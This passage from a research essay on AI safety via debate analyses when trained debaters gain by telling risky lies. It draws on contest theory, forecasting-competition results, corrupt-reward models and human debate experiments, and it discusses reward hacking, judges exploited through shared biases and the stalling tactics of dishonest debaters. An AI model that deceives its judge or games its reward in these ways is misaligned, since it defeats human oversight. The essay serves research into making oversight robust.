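Economists find the same behaviour in contests. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two contestants who pay a running cost to stay in a race. Each can advance at a steady speed or take a risky move with random results. The race ends at a random moment, and whoever is ahead takes the whole prize. The follower gives up if the gap becomes too large, but until then it always takes the risky move, however low the average return. If it played safe, the leader could too, the gap would never change, and the follower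 would be paying to stay in a race it was sure to lose. The leader plays safe unless the risky move is better on average. In an extended model where the loser also gets a prize, the follower still gambles for as long as it stays in.

### A worked example

Suppose the judge scores each debater on the impression they make and picks the one with the higher score. Alice, who has the better answer, gets a score drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Bob's score has mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1 if he argues candidly, and mean −0.7 and standard deviation 2 if he tells a risky lie. The lie makes a worse impression on average but can turn out very well or very badly.

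The gap between two independent normal draws is also normal. If Bob's number has mean m and spread s, the gap has mean m and spread √(1 + s²), and his chance of winning is Φ(m / √(1 + s²)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Being candid gives him a chance of Φ(−0.5/√2), or about 36.2%. Lying gives him Φ(−0.7/√5), or about 37.7%, so he does better to lie. If Bob were scored by the average gap instead, he would get −0.5 for being candid and −0.7 for lying, so he would do better to be candid.

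How tempted Bob is to lie depends on how far behind he is. In the next table, lying always lowers his mean by 0.2 and doubles his spread.

| Bob's mean if candid | Chance of winning if candid | Chance of winning with the lie |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| −0.5 | 36.2% | 37.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| +0.5 | 63.8% | 55.3% |

Lying earns Bob a higher reward than candor when his mean falls below about −0.34. Training with this rule would teach a debater to be candid when the debate is close and to lie when it is going badly, so a researcher who checked only close debates would miss the lying. The formula also has no term for truth, so a true long shot with the same mean and spread would earn the same reward as the lie.

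The debater who is behind may even be the one with the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study of debates between humans, attributes 8% of the judges' wrong decisions partly to the honest debater saying something false that the opponent then exposed.

A losing model may not know that it is behind. According to *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), language models are overconfident even when they debate copies of themselves and so have exactly a 50% chance of winning. This may make deliberate gambling less likely, but training can still teach a debater to lie in bad positions, without the debater estimating its chances, if lies earn more reward there than candour does.

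### What the standard theory leaves out

The theory behind the PSPACE result doesn't capture any of this, because its judge is a deterministic program that always gives the same verdict on the same debate. With perfect players, every position is then either won or lost, and a debater in a lost position loses no matter what it says. In his forum comment, Irving therefore called for a more precise model that could show which self-play schemes hold up better when humans make mistakes. In the existing theory, two schemes that both reach PSPACE look equally good, even if one starts to reward lies as soon as the judge is wrong one time in a hundred.

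The deterministic judge is only part of the explanation. Scoring in Go is also deterministic, but players who are behind still start fights because their opponent may make a mistake. Similarly, Alice may fail to find the flaw in Bob's lie even if the judge would recognise it at once. A model that explains why a losing debater takes risks must allow either the judge or the players to make mistakes, and the model behind the PSPACE result allows neither.

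Irving suggested that the missing model might be related to corrupt-reward decision processes, which Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues introduced for a single learner in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). These processes add a corruption function C to the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), but the agent observes only C_s(Ṙ(s)). In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which gave it a high observed reward but lost it every race. Unlike random noise, this error is the same each time, so it doesn't average out over many attempts.

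Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows the environment. If the corruption can take any form, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof gives each environment a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function cancels the change. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so any true reward it gains in one it loses in the other. For example, a house robot may get its maximum reward in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor, but it can't tell whether the false reward is the one it gets there or the one it gets for baking cakes.

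They therefore assume that certain states are safe and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even under these assumptions, an agent that reasons about the true reward can end up with nearly the worst possible regret, because it still can't find out which states are corrupt. It helps if the agent can learn about one state's reward from other states. If it has more than 2q such observations, the majority must be right, since at most q can be wrong.

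A state in a debate would be everything said so far, the true reward would depend on whether the debater had been truthful and useful, and the observed reward would be the verdict. A risky lie would be an action that leads by chance to either a state where Alice has exposed the lie or a corrupt state where the judge believes it. One could then compare schemes by how much true reward they lose when the judge misjudges at most q positions, which is close to what Irving asked for. But the model has only one agent, and in a debate an opponent can steer towards corrupt states or away from them. Someone would first have to extend the model to games.

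Everitt and colleagues also study quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among good options instead of always taking the best-looking one. This helps if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses quantilisation to vary how hard debaters optimise against a judge.

### Remedies that keep two players

A designer can also keep two players and change the rewards for each verdict. The table below applies several reward rules to the worked example. The gap is Bob's number minus Alice's.

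| What Bob receives | Candid play | Risky lie | Better for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss (chance of winning) | 36.2% | 37.7% | Lie |
| The gap, without limits | −0.500 | −0.700 | Candour |
| The gap, cut off at ±2 | −0.417 | −0.435 | Candour |
| The gap, cut off at ±1 | −0.256 | −0.238 | Lie |
| The confidence of a decisive judge | 38.6% | 38.8% | Lie |
| The confidence of a hesitant judge | 41.9% | 40.8% | Candour |
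| Win or loss on the average of nine debates | 14.4% | 17.4% | Lie |

Irving and colleagues propose graded scores. The judge awards Alice any score a between −1 and 1, and Bob gets −a. They expect this to penalise a move that raises the variance and worsens the mean, but the table shows that whether it does depends on the scale. If the score stops at a gap of ±1, Bob's lie lands below the lower limit about 45% of the time, and his score can't fall any further. The judge therefore has to use a scale on which few debates reach either end, and has to distinguish a poor performance from a terrible one. Irving and colleagues say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

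Rewarding each debater with the judge's confidence in it has the same weakness, since confidence can't go below 0% or above 100%. In the table, a gap of 1 makes the decisive judge 84% sure of the winner and the hesitant judge 69% sure. Honesty gets a higher average reward than lying only with the hesitant judge. A judge who voted at random in proportion to its confidence would produce the same average rewards, so noisy verdicts can act as smooth scores, as Irving and colleagues note. The lie's extra spread creates the temptation to gamble, and noise that affects every argument equally weakens that temptation. But this noise also lets Bob's weaker answer win more often, so the debaters learn less from each verdict.

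By contrast, Kenton and colleagues reward a debater with its share of eight sampled votes, which doesn't change a losing debater's temptation to take risks. The expected share equals the chance of winning a single vote, so sampling more votes only makes the reward less variable.

Rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence also requires that confidence to be well founded. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's verdicts after a debate were right 61.3% of the time overall and 75.0% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Their confidence was informative but too high, so rewards based on it would resemble those of the decisive judge, who makes lying worthwhile.

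Repeating a debate averages out luck, but each repetition gives the judge more to read. In the table, averaging nine independent debates makes Bob lose more often whether or not he lies, but lying is still his better choice, and its advantage grows from 1.5 to 3 percentage points. Repetition helps earlier, when a debater chooses which answer to defend. The weaker answer now wins at most 17% of the time instead of 38%, so the debater has more reason to choose the better one.

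A debater who is behind could also honestly admit ignorance. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward this if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. In the vacation debate, Alice could argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to rank. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no comparable advantage of Alaska offsets. Two players arguing over a long game could test a claim of ignorance by playing. If one says that the game can't be decided within 100 moves and the other then wins within 100, the claim was false.

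In the worked example, Bob does better with an argued admission of ignorance than with the lie only if the admission succeeds more than 37.7% of the time. If the judge accepts admissions too easily, every losing debater will make one and the debates will become useless. Researchers would notice this, but they might not notice debaters who fail to admit ignorance when they should. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which an auditor flags suspect answers for a judge to review. Abstentions get their own score and never go to the judge, which saves the judge work but means nobody checks whether they were justified.

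In Liu's model, the gap at which the follower gives up grows without limit as the cost of staying in the contest falls to zero. Ordinary debate has no such cost, which suggests another change: a small penalty for each further statement, credited to the opponent to keep the game zero-sum. This might make a losing debater resign sooner, but it would also cut short some honest replies.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

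The worked example assumes that the judge's errors are random, but some are systematic. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges overlooked a clear argument in 38% of the debates they got wrong, and a dishonest debater appealed to the judge's false intuition in 29%. A second judge may notice the overlooked argument but may well share the false intuition. If so, a lie that appeals to that intuition is no longer a gamble, because it works whenever the debater has a chance to use it.

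Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) analyse this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that they show how systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and propose diverse juries as a possible defence. It also reports tests of juries. After a debate, individual human judges were right 57.6% of the time, majority votes 62.5%, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Juries made up of copies of one language model did not reliably improve when they grew from three members to seven. When most members shared an error, the vote preserved it, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted. The debaters in these tests argued assigned positions, so the juries did not face arguments that training had optimised to exploit a shared weakness. Kenton and colleagues expect such exploitation unless the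 protocol restricts the players.

Graded scores make the choice of voting rule harder. *RoPoLL* shows that a single corrupted judge can shift a plain average of scores by any amount, and that a more robust average can tolerate corruption in up to half the jury. But a robust average gives little weight to extreme scores, even when they are accurate. If only two of nine judges recognize a lie and score it very low, their scores may barely count.

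Any guarantee needs some assumption about how often judges err. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which is about a person questioning a single model, uses two error rates that have to be supplied for each application: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, models the judge as a function that returns a probability distribution over answers. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and nobody knows which ones.

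The post then changes the rules of the debate. Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may replace the judge's answers to any set of questions with his own, as long as the set makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions. With perfect players, Alice wins only if her argument survives every set of errors up to that size.

The fraction of questions that the judge gets wrong depends on which questions are counted. The judge might err on only 1% of the questions that people normally meet, but trained debaters could steer every debate to questions in that 1%. Researchers could instead count the questions that arise in trained debates, which they can observe, but they would still have to assume that the judge answers most of them correctly.

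A commenter also objected that Alice can lose even if she is right. Suppose the question is whether a particular computer program ever stops running, and the judge is reliable on such questions. The questions that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can rewrite all of them. Another commenter asked how to measure ε without knowing the right answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could supply better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little.

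*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* instead lets Bob win if he can show that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the claims that support it. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If Alice says that exactly 50 do, one misjudged paper would reverse the result, and Bob can win by pointing this out. If she says that two thirds do and her conclusion is false, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counts in her favour, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of those at random.

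The debate then moves to the paper Bob picked, which Alice has to defend in the same way. If it goes three levels deep, Bob catches a lie with a probability of at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so a single debate gives a liar very good odds. It takes about 290 debates to reduce a liar's chance of never being caught to 1%, far fewer than the 970,000 or so claims in the full tree. Honesty is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

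This result still uses a deterministic judge. The randomness comes from Bob's sampling, and the sensitivity rule matters because people's judgments of individual papers are fuzzy. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can work with substantially fewer questions if it treats human judgment as a black box, so doing better requires some knowledge of how people judge. *Can we trust the judge* proposes modelling the judge with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how strongly they lean towards one answer. The model's noisy impressions resemble those in the worked example, but researchers would estimate them from experiments with real judges.

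## How the number of debaters and the share of winners change risk-taking

Irving's forum comment suggests that more players might reduce the temptation to lie, but it doesn't explain how. Contest theory offers a possible mechanism, in which the share of contestants who win matters more than the number who compete. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) shows that contestants do better by taking more risk if fewer than half of them win, and less risk if more than half win. If the same holds for debate, adding debaters reduces risky lying only if the payoff rule rewards most of them, and increases it under winner-take-all, where only the top debater is rewarded.

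### Why the dividing line is one half

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are equally good debaters, and Bob takes a gamble that is equally likely to put him first or last. If only the top debater gets a reward, the gamble raises his chance of getting one from one third to one half. If the top two get one, it lowers his chance from two thirds to one half. With only two debaters and one winner, his chance is one half whether he gambles or not.

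In two-player debate with a single winner, the share of winners is always one half, and at that share a wild gamble neither helps nor hurts an evenly matched debater. With three or more debaters, the designer can choose the share of winners.

Milder gambles follow the same rule. In a very large field, individual luck averages out, so the score that earns a reward is practically fixed. Call it t. If Bob's score is normal with mean m and standard deviation s, his chance of a reward is

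Φ((m − t) / s).

A larger s brings the fraction closer to zero and Bob's chance closer to one half, which helps him if m is below t and hurts him if m is above t. If fewer than half of a field of equally good debaters win, t lies above their common mean and each of them gains from extra spread. If more than half win, t lies below the mean and extra spread hurts them all.

### Bob's lie in a larger field

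In the two-player example, Bob's score had mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1 if he was candid, and mean −0.7 and standard deviation 2 if he lied. The next table gives his chance of a reward against opponents whose scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last two columns give the chance for an evenly matched debater, whose mean score is 0 if candid and −0.2 if lying.

| Debaters | Who gets a reward | Bob, candid | Bob, lying | Even debater, candid | Even debater, lying |
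|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The top one | 36.2% | 37.7% | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| Three | The top one | 20.6% | 28.0% | 33.3% | 36.2% |
| Three | The top two | 51.7% | 47.4% | 66.7% | 56.6% |
| Large field | The top tenth | 3.7% | 16.1% | 10.0% | 22.9% |
| Large field | The top half | 30.9% | 36.3% | 50.0% | 46.0% |
| Large field | All but the bottom tenth | 78.3% | 61.4% | 90.0% | 70.6% |

Adding a third debater can strengthen or weaken the incentive to lie, depending on the payoff rule. Under winner-take-all, it increases Bob's gain from lying from 1.5 to 7.4 percentage points and gives the evenly matched debater a reason to lie, which two-player debate does not. If the top two of three are rewarded instead, Bob and the evenly matched debater both do better by being honest.

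In the large field, a debater gains from lying if its candid mean is more than 0.2 below the score needed for a reward. When only the top tenth are rewarded, that score is 1.28, so every debater with a candid mean below 1.08 gains from lying, including debaters who are well above average. When all but the bottom tenth are rewarded, the score is −1.28, so only debaters with a candid mean below −1.48 gain from lying.

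A debater with a candid mean of −2 escapes the bottom tenth 24% of the time if candid and 32% of the time if lying. Rewarding more debaters changes how far behind a debater must be before lying improves its chances, but a debater far enough behind will still gamble.

### When everybody gambles

The table covers only the case where the other debaters are candid. In self-play they learn along with Bob, so if lying increases the expected reward, many of them will start to lie and the score needed for a reward will change.

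For evenly matched debaters, this makes no difference to the choice. A score above 0.2 is reached by 42% of candid debaters and 42% of lying ones, and so by 42% of any mixture. Whatever the others do, lying works better if the rule rewards less than 42% of the field, because the score needed is then above 0.2, and candour works better if it rewards more. The line is at 42% instead of one half because this lie also lowers the score by 0.2 points on average. Gaba and colleagues find the same pattern in their model when all contestants can adjust their risk. The best response to anything the others do is to take more risk if the share of winners is low and less if it is high.

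When debaters differ in strength, one debater's best choice can depend on whether the others lie. For example, under a rule that rewards the top 30%, a debater with a candid mean of 0.5 might face opponents of average strength. If the opponents are candid, this stronger debater wins a reward 49% of the time by being candid and 46% by lying. If they all lie, it wins a reward 36% of the time by being candid and 39% by lying, so it should lie too.

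Nutz and Zhang (2021), in *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, analyze a contest in which every player freely chooses how much risk to take. Each player watches its own score move at random, hidden from the others, and decides when to stop. A score that reaches zero stays there. Final scores determine the players' ranks, and each rank has a fixed prize. The game has exactly one equilibrium, and players take more risk in it when the prizes are more unequal.

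If every score starts at 1 and has no upward or downward trend, their formulas give these results:

| Players | Equal prizes for | Standard deviation of the final score | Chance of ending below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The top one | 0.58 | 25% |
| Three | The top one | 0.89 | 41% |
| Three | The top two | 0.45 | 18% |
| Ten | The top one | 2.06 | 72% |
| Ten | The top nine | 0.23 | 6% |

The average final score is 1 in every row, so the rows differ only in risk. Under winner-take-all, going from two players to ten nearly triples the chance of a bad result. Giving prizes to nine of the ten players almost eliminates that chance.

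If gambling lowers scores on average, which is modelled as a downward trend, more equal prizes also raise the average result. Winner-take-all prizes do the most damage when the trend is only slightly downward, because players then keep gambling for a long time. In debate, the analogue would be lies that make only a slightly worse impression than honest answers. A lie that usually backfires badly deters debaters even without more equal prizes.

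Nutz and Zhang also ask which prizes are best for a sponsor who cares about the score at a particular rank. Winner-take-all gives the highest top score, even when gambling lowers the average. With ten players and no trend, the fifth-ranked player's score is highest when the top seven get equal prizes. A company that wants the best design from an architecture competition may want contestants to take risks, since it can discard all but the best entry. This reasoning fails in a debate if the top-scoring answer is a lie that the judge believes.

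### Paying only the best forecaster

Forecasting competitions are the closest well-studied relative of a debate among many players, because contestants choose what to report and can gain from misreporting. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) starts with an example of two forecasters. One believes an event has probability 0.8, and the other believes it has probability 0.9. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast y scores 1 − (y − x)², and the higher score wins.

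If both forecasters are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports 0.95, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. The exaggeration lowers her expected score from 0.840 to 0.8175 but quadruples her chance of winning.

Adding rivals can leave an honest forecaster with no chance of winning. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) describes a forecaster who thinks an event has a probability of 0.5 and knows that two rivals will report 0.1 and 0.9. Whether or not the event happens, one rival's report will be closer to the outcome than an honest report of 0.5.

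Real contestants behave this way. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 competition to predict college basketball results, told the company he had modelled his competitors' likely submissions as well as the games. He then looked for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always give forecasters a strict reason to be truthful. A fixed rule has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster has infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must do equally well. They therefore use a lottery:

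1. All n forecasters report a probability at the same time.
2. When the outcome is known, each report receives a score between 0 and 1, such as the quadratic score above.
3. Each forecaster starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser adds 1/n times the difference between that forecaster's score and the average score of the others.
4. The organiser draws the winner at random with these chances, which are never negative and always add up to one.

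In symbols, forecaster i wins with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n)(Rᵢ − the average of the other scores),

where Rᵢ is forecaster i's score. A forecaster can't influence the other scores, so the only way to raise fᵢ is to raise the expected value of Rᵢ. The quadratic score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an honest report gives the highest expected score, so honesty also gives the best chance of the prize. In the example, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she reports 0.8 and 49.4% if she reports 0.95.

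These percentages also show that the lottery barely favours good forecasters over bad ones. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 20% for ten forecasters. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest that favours the more accurate forecaster can do so more strongly than this lottery does. With many events, the organiser can hold one lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of the prize then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. This version is truthful if news about one event wouldn't change anyone's forecast of another.

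According to Frongillo and colleagues, the number of events the lotteries need grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. Another mechanism chooses each forecaster with a probability that rises exponentially with their total score. It is only approximately truthful, but the number of events it needs grows in proportion to log n. Going from 10 forecasters to 100 multiplies the number of events by 20 for the lotteries and by 2 for the other mechanism.

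Correlated events reduce the evidence further. A hundred events that always turn out alike count as one. Similarly, if a judge has a fixed bias, a hundred verdicts based on the same false intuition may be little evidence of which debater is better.

A training program doesn't need the lottery, because a reward can be any number. It could reward each debater with its own score minus the average score of the others. This extends the two-player graded score to n players, and the rewards would still add up to zero. In the worked example, Bob would then expect −0.5 for candour and −0.7 for the lie however many debaters took part, so the number of debaters wouldn't affect the temptation to gamble. The judge's scale would still have to be wide enough for the worst lies, as in the two-player case.

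Witkowski and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to debate, however, because it requires an event whose outcome eventually becomes known and a score that rewards honest beliefs about it. A debate has only the judge's opinion, which may be wrong in the same way every time.

### Leaders who play too safe

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the best forecaster in an ordinary competition can still have an incentive to misreport, even when the competition covers many events. Organisers often assume that enough events make these competitions honest because luck averages out. In the paper's example, each coin in a set favours one side, and only one forecaster knows which. The others report 0.5 for every coin.

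Suppose each coin favours its side with probability 0.9. If the informed forecaster reports 0.9, she wins when the favoured sides come up more than 70% of the time, because the actual frequency is then closer to 0.9 than to 0.5. If she reports 0.7, she wins when they come up more than 60% of the time. The less accurate forecast therefore wins whenever the honest one would, and in some other cases too. With 32 coins the gain is tiny, because the honest forecast already loses less than once in a thousand competitions. But there is still some gain with any larger number of coins, and Monroe and colleagues show that no equilibrium is close to truthful.

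A debater who is far ahead might make vaguer claims than it believes to avoid giving opponents anything to attack, much as a team with a big lead slows the game down. Rules that discourage gambling may therefore lead debaters to understate their beliefs instead of making bold false claims. Understatement is probably less dangerous, but it isn't honest either.

Monroe and colleagues also find that two forecasters in an ordinary competition report close to their beliefs if each is uncertain how the other will score and both have a reasonable chance of winning, roughly between 20% and 80%. The remaining distortion shrinks as the number of events grows, provided the two stay evenly matched. They expect the distortion to grow quickly with more than two forecasters, because each must then beat the best of the others instead of one typical rival. They haven't proved this, but it agrees with the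 contest results. Two may be the best number of players for a winner-take-all payoff rule.

### Exposing a rival in a crowd

In all these models, contestants affect only their own scores. A debater can also lower a rival's score by refuting its arguments, and two-player debate depends on debaters having a reason to do this. The theorems above therefore don't cover debate, and what follows about debate is inference.

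Adding debaters could encourage honesty, since a lie is less likely to succeed when more opponents can notice and attack it. But each opponent also gains less by attacking it. Suppose the debaters are evenly matched and one of them can push a rival into last place by exposing a lie. That debater's chance of a reward changes as follows.

| Debaters | Who gets a reward | Before exposing a rival | After |
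|---|---|---|---|
| Two | The top one | 50% | 100% |
| Three | The top one | 33% | 50% |
| Three | The top two | 67% | 100% |
| Ten | The top one | 10% | 11% |
| Ten | The top nine | 90% | 100% |

When one debater exposes a lie, every other debater who hasn't lied gains just as much, so each may leave that work to another. Rewarding every debater except the one ranked last preserves more of the incentive to expose lies than winner-take-all does, but far less than two-player debate does.

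If the top two of three debaters win, the leading two have no further reason to check each other's claims once the third is clearly last. A debater can then win despite lying, as long as another has told a worse lie. This rule also resembles the earlier game in which Alice and Bob vouch for each other's false answer and Carol, who tells the truth, loses.

Gaba and colleagues' result about correlation is consistent with this. Contestants do better by differing from the others when few win, and by resembling them when many win. A debater can resemble the others by giving the popular answer in the usual way. If most copies of a model share a misconception, a debater that corrects it risks last place, while one that repeats it is probably safe. The payoff rule that discourages risky lies therefore also discourages a lone dissenter, who may be the only debater to notice the error.

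### Copies and unlikely answers

Copies of one model tend to make similar arguments and mistakes, so their scores rise and fall together. Suppose that a factor shared by all the copies accounts for three quarters of the variance of each candid score in the large field, and that Bob's lie succeeds or fails independently of that factor.

Candid copies score so much alike that Bob's small deficit nearly always shows, and he can avoid this by doing something different. If the top tenth get a reward, his chance is 1% when candid and 27% when lying, compared with 4% and 16% when scores are independent. If all but the bottom tenth get one, his chance is 61% when candid and 49% when lying, so candour is still favoured, but by 12 percentage points instead of the 17 with independent scores.

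Debaters have a further incentive to give different answers if they choose their answers and the winners share a fixed prize. *Analysis of a Poisson-picking symmetric winners-take-all game with randomized payoffs* (Molina, 2019) describes three friends who each put one unit of money into a pool and bet on a match. The favourite has a 60% chance of winning, and those who back the winner split the pool. If two friends back the favourite and the third backs the underdog, the third wins three units 40% of the time, for an average profit of 0.2 units. Joining the other two would make no profit. With only two friends, backing the favourite is always best.

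With n players, if everyone else backs the favourite, the underdog is worth backing when its chance of winning exceeds 1/n. For example, an 11% chance is enough with ten players. In the symmetric equilibrium of the three-player game, each friend backs the underdog 20% of the time, even though they all think it is less likely to win.

If the judge's verdict replaced the match result, a model trained by this game could learn to give the less likely answer one time in five. This matters because users of a trained debater may see only its opening answer. The variety might be useful during training, because unusual answers would get examined, but the deployed model would need some other way to pick the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

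### What safer play costs

If most debaters were rewarded, training would do little to improve a debater that was already comfortably better than the worst. In the large field, raising a candid debater's mean from 1 to 2 increases its chance of reaching the top tenth from 39% to 76%, but its chance of avoiding the bottom tenth only from 98.9% to 99.9%.

Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, study contestants who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to add. They find that winner-take-all produces the highest average effort for a wide range of effort costs. In the same contest without risk-taking, winner-take-all produces the least effort if each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and the most if it costs less.

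Risk-taking removes this difference because contestants can get a random result in whichever way is easier, by varying their effort or by making a steady effort and adding luck. A sponsor who dislikes variable results therefore has to accept less effort from contestants to reduce the variation. Kim and colleagues also report that earlier work by Fang and Noe found that when ability is fixed, more equal prizes reduce risk-taking, which helps promotion contests select better candidates.

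It's unclear how far this applies to debaters. In Kim and colleagues' contests, effort lowers a contestant's payoff, whereas longer reasoning usually doesn't lower a model's reward unless the designer penalizes computation. With such a penalty, a debater under a generous payoff rule may stop searching for flaws early.

The share of winners also affects who works hardest. In *Player strength and effort in contests*, Giebe and Gürtler (2024) analyse contests with at least three players of unequal strength. They show that stronger players work harder than weaker ones under winner-take-all, and less hard when everyone except the last gets the same prize. Their proof assumes that each further unit of effort is sufficiently more burdensome than the last. This could be a problem for debate, because the strongest debater may be the one best able to find a subtle flaw. Rewarding everyone except the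 last equally keeps weaker debaters candid, but would give the strongest the least reason to look for that flaw.

Finally, adding debaters gives the judge more work. Finding the worst of ten arguments takes at least nine pairwise comparisons, and having every pair debate once takes 45 debates. The judge can also get any verdict near the line between reward and no reward wrong. Identifying a debater who has been caught in a lie may be easier than deciding which of several good answers is best, but none of these studies tested that with a judge of debates. Training algorithms also work less well with many players, as Irving said in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019).

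## Splitting one debater into several agents

A designer can also add players without adding rivals, by dividing a debater so that one agent makes Alice's opening statement and another makes her reply. The agents may get separate rewards, so that no agent is penalized for another's mistakes. They may also have separate information, so that none can adjust its story to match what another has said. Irving and colleagues proposed separate rewards in 2018, and a team at OpenAI worked on separate information in 2019.

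### A new pair at every step

In ordinary debate, Alice gets a single reward for all her statements. If her second statement was false, whether she lied or made a mistake, she has a reason to defend it in her seventh, because she may lose the debate if she admits the error.

Irving and colleagues suggest treating each step as a contest between two new agents. At step n, Aliceₙ and Bobₙ each make a statement. The judge sees all the statements and decides who won each contest, and the rewards within a pair add up to zero. Alice₇ competes only with Bob₇. If Alice₂ lied, Alice₇ loses nothing when the lie comes out, and she may win her own contest by exposing it.

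Splitting each debater into several agents also removes much of the motive for the risky lies in Irving's question. A debater gambles when it is behind, often because of something it said earlier. Alice₇ is not held back by earlier statements. If she and Bob₇ are copies of one network and speak at the same time after reading the same transcript, they start level, and in the worked example an evenly matched debater doesn't benefit from lying. A ten-step debate would have twenty separately rewarded players, but each contest would still have two contestants and one winner. Half the players would therefore win, and the judge wouldn't have to reward most of a large field.

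The last pair is a weak point because no later pair can answer a lie by Alice₁₀, and if the two statements are simultaneous, Bob₁₀ can't answer it either. Ending the debate at a random step would at least keep a pair from knowing that it is the last.

Irving and colleagues think the pairwise game may be stronger than two-player debate because it can simulate any two-player protocol. If the judge gives every Alice the same score, the Alices have the same incentives as a single Alice. The researchers know of no natural way to simulate the pairwise game with two players. One could give a single Alice the sum of her scores at each step, but she would still lose the points she had earned from an earlier lie if she exposed it.

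The simulation is inexact, because a single Alice can plan several turns together, while a team of Alices may get stuck with a worse strategy. Suppose the best opening wins only if Alice₃ follows it with a particular rebuttal, which Alice₃ has never learned because Alice₁ never opens that way. Neither gains by changing alone, so a worse opening can be part of a Nash equilibrium. A single Alice could switch to the better opening by changing both turns. The difference disappears if every Alice replies well even in positions that never come up, but training gives little practice in such positions. The teams whose equilibria Anagnostides and colleagues found harder to compute have the same lack of coordination.

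### The cost of judging a statement in the middle

The judge in the pairwise game has to decide whether a statement in the middle of a debate was good, which Irving and colleagues think may be much harder than judging the whole debate. An amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but can't tell which moves were mistakes, even with a full record of the game.

Whole debates are harder to judge than the comparison with Go suggests. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that in OpenAI's first physics debates between people, which had few rules, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not reliably pick the honest side. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or asked new ones to gain time.

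The team then made each round narrower than the one before. Both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The winner of the last round wins the debate. The judge needs to assess only a small claim, but unlike a typical statement in the middle of a debate, the debaters have already chosen it and broken it down.

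Barnes and colleagues ran into a version of this difficulty when a round ended without a challenged objection. The judge then had to assess the remaining claims by drawing conclusions from what the debaters had not contested. The team told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have held up, and that there were no other obvious objections the judges would have accepted. The team was fairly sure this was not the right way to reason. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance of success, and the honest debater should challenge it only if doing so improves their own odds. Concessions therefore partly reflect the debaters' tactics. A judge who scores every pair would have to make this kind of inference at every step.

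Picking a winner for each pair also encourages debaters to exaggerate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, a judge who picks the better forecast will prefer the dishonest one 98% of the time. They therefore replaced wins with a proper scoring rule based on how much evidence the outcome gives for one debater over the other. Measured in natural logarithms, the exaggerator gains 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, so the honest debater scores about 0.09 points higher on average. The judge of a pairwise debate would need a scoring rule like this for each step, and would need to know the outcome to apply it.

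Scoring one randomly chosen pair per debate would cut the number of verdicts and, on average, leave the incentives unchanged, as long as the agents don't know which pair the judge will pick. The judge would still have to read the whole debate and understand the chosen step.

### A word with two meanings

The OpenAI team separated information between agents because narrowing the rounds had created a problem. Debaters had 250 characters for an argument, too few to define unfamiliar terms, so the dishonest debater could decide what a term meant after seeing which part of the argument was under attack.

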